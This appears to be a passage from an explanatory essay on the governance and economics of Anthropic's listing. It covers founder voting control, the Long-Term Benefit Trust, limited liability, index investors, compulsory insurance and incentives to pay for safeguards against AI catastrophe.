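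The price of Anthropic's debt is also a poor measure of how much catastrophic risk investors expect. Mowshowitz reports that its junior debt yields about 8.5%. If safe government debt paid 4%, the difference would compensate lenders for roughly a 4% chance each year of losing everything. That 4% could include a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, but it could also be entirely the risk of ordinary business failure.

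Once Anthropic's shares have traded for some months, researchers can run event studies on its future lapses. But a single company's share price is very noisy. If it typically moves 4% a day for unrelated reasons, it will typically move about 7% over three days (4% × √3), so a fall would have to reach about twice that, or 14%, before researchers could confidently attribute it to the news.

British companies that had wronged their own customers or investors lost an average of 2.62% of their market value in the study by Armour and colleagues. The same percentage loss for Anthropic, at its first closing price, would be about $34bn. Managers would notice a loss of that size, but researchers probably couldn't distinguish it from ordinary movements in the share price.

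### Who could overrule the founders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many shares the public buys. The seven founders hold that share through a company called Founder LLC, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters, although the seven together own only about 10% of the company.

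| Group | Votes | Other leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | Include the chief executive and president |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Can remove those directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Can sell their shares |
| Employees | Votes on a few special matters | Can leave for a rival |
| Amazon and Google | No general vote on their Class N shares | Supply computing power and own nearly 15% and about 13% |

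The trust has the strongest formal position of anyone outside the management. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can change the majority of the board that oversees him. However, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's own rules let the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 to reverse their board's decision.

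The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI safety research, though the drug industry has long tested dangerous products before release.

Public shareholders can protest by selling, which lowers the share price. Whether the founders need to care depends on how soon they must raise more money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and that $69.8bn of its commitments for chips, data centres and other purchases fell due within a year. Anthropic could probably ignore its share price for a year or two, but doing so for a decade would be much harder because its commitments total about $895bn.

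Those commitments also make caution more expensive. Anthropic will owe roughly $17bn for an average 90 days of the coming year, whether or not it trains a new model. A pause would waste less than that, because Anthropic would still use much of the computing power to serve customers. But commitments this large require its revenue to keep growing, and holding back new models puts that growth at risk.

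The listing may give staff some independence. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and most other restrictions on selling end within 180 days. An employee who has sold her shares can criticise the company without making herself poorer and can afford to resign, but she also has less reason to care what happens to the company afterwards.

### Shareholder proposals on AI risk

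Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are only advisory, but boards often respond when a large minority supports one. Proposals asking AI companies to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation have lost. One at Microsoft in December 2023 received about a fifth of the votes, and similar ones at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 did slightly worse. Mark Zuckerberg's own votes were enough to defeat the Meta proposal.

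Activists who lose such votes may still be right about the risk. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Those shareholders had foreseen a problem that would harm children and cost investors money, but they could not make the company avoid it.

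KSL reports that the founders' votes will decide such proposals at Anthropic. If the founders opposed a proposal on AI risk, it would fail by 49.9% to 50.1% even if every other vote supported it. If 40% of the other votes backed it, the official result would be 20% in favour, so anyone gauging investors' concern would have to subtract the founders' votes first.

### Why a catastrophe is cheaper for shareholders

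Even if public shareholders controlled the company, they would still have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because they have limited liability. A shareholder can lose what she paid for her shares, but victims can't claim more from her.

Suppose a company worth $1.5tn has a 1% chance each year of causing $20tn of harm, about a sixth of the world's annual output. Both the chance and the harm are invented. For $50bn a year, the company could halve the chance to 0.5%. The table shows what this safeguard is worth to different groups. The middle row is for investors who own a slice of every listed company, assuming a quarter of the harm is reflected in share prices.

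| Who benefits | Loss in the catastrophe | Yearly value of halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| The company's shareholders | $1.5tn | $7.5bn |
| Investors who own the whole market | $5tn | $25bn |
| Everyone | $20tn | $100bn |

The safeguard would give society $100bn a year in benefits for $50bn, so the company should buy it. But its shareholders would gain only 0.5% × $1.5tn, or $7.5bn, leaving them $42.5bn a year worse off. Selfish shareholders would refuse any safeguard of this strength that costs between $7.5bn and $100bn a year, even though society would want it.

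Tougher courts would not close this gap. Even if a judge ordered the company to pay for all the harm, it could pay at most $1.5tn, and probably far less after such a disaster. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The gap also exists even though Anthropic could afford the safeguard. It earned $17bn of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the $50bn cost is about nine months of revenue, and it had more than $100bn in cash.

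The result depends on the safeguard lasting only a year. If a single payment of $50bn halved the chance permanently, shareholders would recover it in about seven years, ignoring interest. Selfish owners might therefore pay for durable protection, such as more secure data centres. They have less reason to pay for careful testing, which the company has to repeat for each new model, perhaps several times a year.

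The case for the safeguard also depends on the invented probability. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, halving it would save society an expected $10bn, so spending $50bn to do so would not be worthwhile. Shareholders would still count only 7.5% of the benefit, and that share is the same at any probability as long as the harm is $20tn.

### Investors who own the whole market

Large pension and index funds own shares in almost every listed company, so they lose money when one company causes a disaster that harms the others. This gives them more reason than other investors to demand safeguards. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, in which case funds that track the index would have to buy its shares.

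In the example, the $50bn safeguard is worth its cost to these investors if at least half of the $20tn of harm falls on companies they own, since 0.5% × $10tn is $50bn. That could happen in a cyberattack that shuts down banks and factories, but it is less likely in a pandemic, where much of the harm is death and illness, which share prices only partly reflect.

These investors would also face much less race pressure. If Anthropic delayed a model and Google took its customers, a fund that owned both would lose little. The fund could in principle ask every listed developer for the same safeguard at the same time, coordination that Amodei says no company can achieve alone. But OpenAI isn't listed yet, and several Chinese developers are beyond these investors' reach. Competition authorities might also object if shareholders persuaded rivals to slow down together.

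The more immediate obstacle is that Anthropic's founders can outvote index funds, which can't sell a company while it remains in their index and so depend on persuasion and voting. Amazon and Google have large stakes but are even less likely to press for restraint. They compete with Anthropic, which has promised to spend $110bn and $114.5bn on their services, according to the Los Angeles Times, so they profit when it uses more computing power.

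### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they cause others. Insurers would charge careless companies more, so companies would pay for their risk every year, not only after a disaster. Insurers would also have their own money at stake, so they would have more reason to inspect a company thoroughly than a reviewer the company pays.

Compulsory insurance adds little incentive to avoid harms that a company could pay for itself, if courts reliably make it pay. A company worth $1.5tn already has good reason to avoid a $10bn lawsuit. The same lawsuit would bankrupt a developer worth $2bn, so compulsory insurance could make a considerable difference for smaller developers.

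Insurance would add the missing incentive to prevent the largest harms, but nobody could sell enough of it. In the example, the $50bn safeguard is worth buying only if the company and its insurer together stand to lose at least $10tn, so the company would need $8.5tn of cover. At a 1% yearly chance of a claim, the annual premium would be at least $85bn, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81bn at the end of October. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. An insurer that promised $8.5tn but couldn't pay it would be judgment-proof in the developer's place, with the same weak incentive to prevent the harm.

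A government could charge each developer a yearly fee equal to the expected harm that the developer would not otherwise pay for. In the example, that is 1% × $18.5tn, or $185bn. The safeguard would cut the fee by $92.5bn, so the company would buy it. But a fee of that size would close a company like Anthropic, which would be the right result only if the chance were 1% and the benefits of its products did not outweigh the danger. If the chance were 0.01%, the fee should be $1.85bn. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer, and the developer knows more about its models than the official setting the fee.

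Mandatory insurance of perhaps tens of billions of dollars seems more practical, although it would not make shareholders care about a $20tn catastrophe. It would pay victims of smaller ones and bring in another set of inspectors, who would probably find some failures that could also lead to something much worse.

### Founders who value safety for its own sake

Anthropic's founders say they started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. If they mean it, they could use their control to put safety ahead of profit when outside shareholders would not. They may lawfully do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or give up opportunities for this reason, NDTV Profit reports.

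The founders' small ownership stake makes this easier because other shareholders would bear 90% of the cost. The $50bn safeguard would cost shareholders a net $42.5bn. The founders, with 10% of the shares, would bear $4.25bn of that, or about $600m from each founder's stake of roughly $20bn. People outside the company would gain $92.5bn. The founders should therefore approve the safeguard if they care about a dollar of harm to others at least as much as about five cents of their own money. Anyone who takes safety seriously should easily meet that condition.

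But founders with this much freedom can also use it badly, and outsiders cannot hold them to their intentions. Musk controls SpaceX even more firmly, and that did not protect the people in Grok's images. The trust is supposed to guard against Anthropic's founders abandoning their intentions, but the founders may be able to overrule it with the employees' help.

Anthropic has a mixed record of making sacrifices for safety. It made them when it held back its Mythos model for months and refused the Pentagon's terms, but it also withdrew its pause pledge. Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also notes that it expects to lose to its competitors unless its models learn to improve themselves. Some of this may be the tone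 that lawyers and bankers prefer, but shareholders who relied on the prospectus may feel misled if Anthropic later stops development while its competitors continue.

Even founders who sincerely care about others may refuse a $50bn safeguard that would lose them the lead, just as a selfish owner would, if they still accept the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge.

The founders' 50.1% voting power expires about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The trust should still elect most of the directors after that, but ordinary shareholders will decide the other general votes. Limited liability will still cap those shareholders' losses at the value of their shares.
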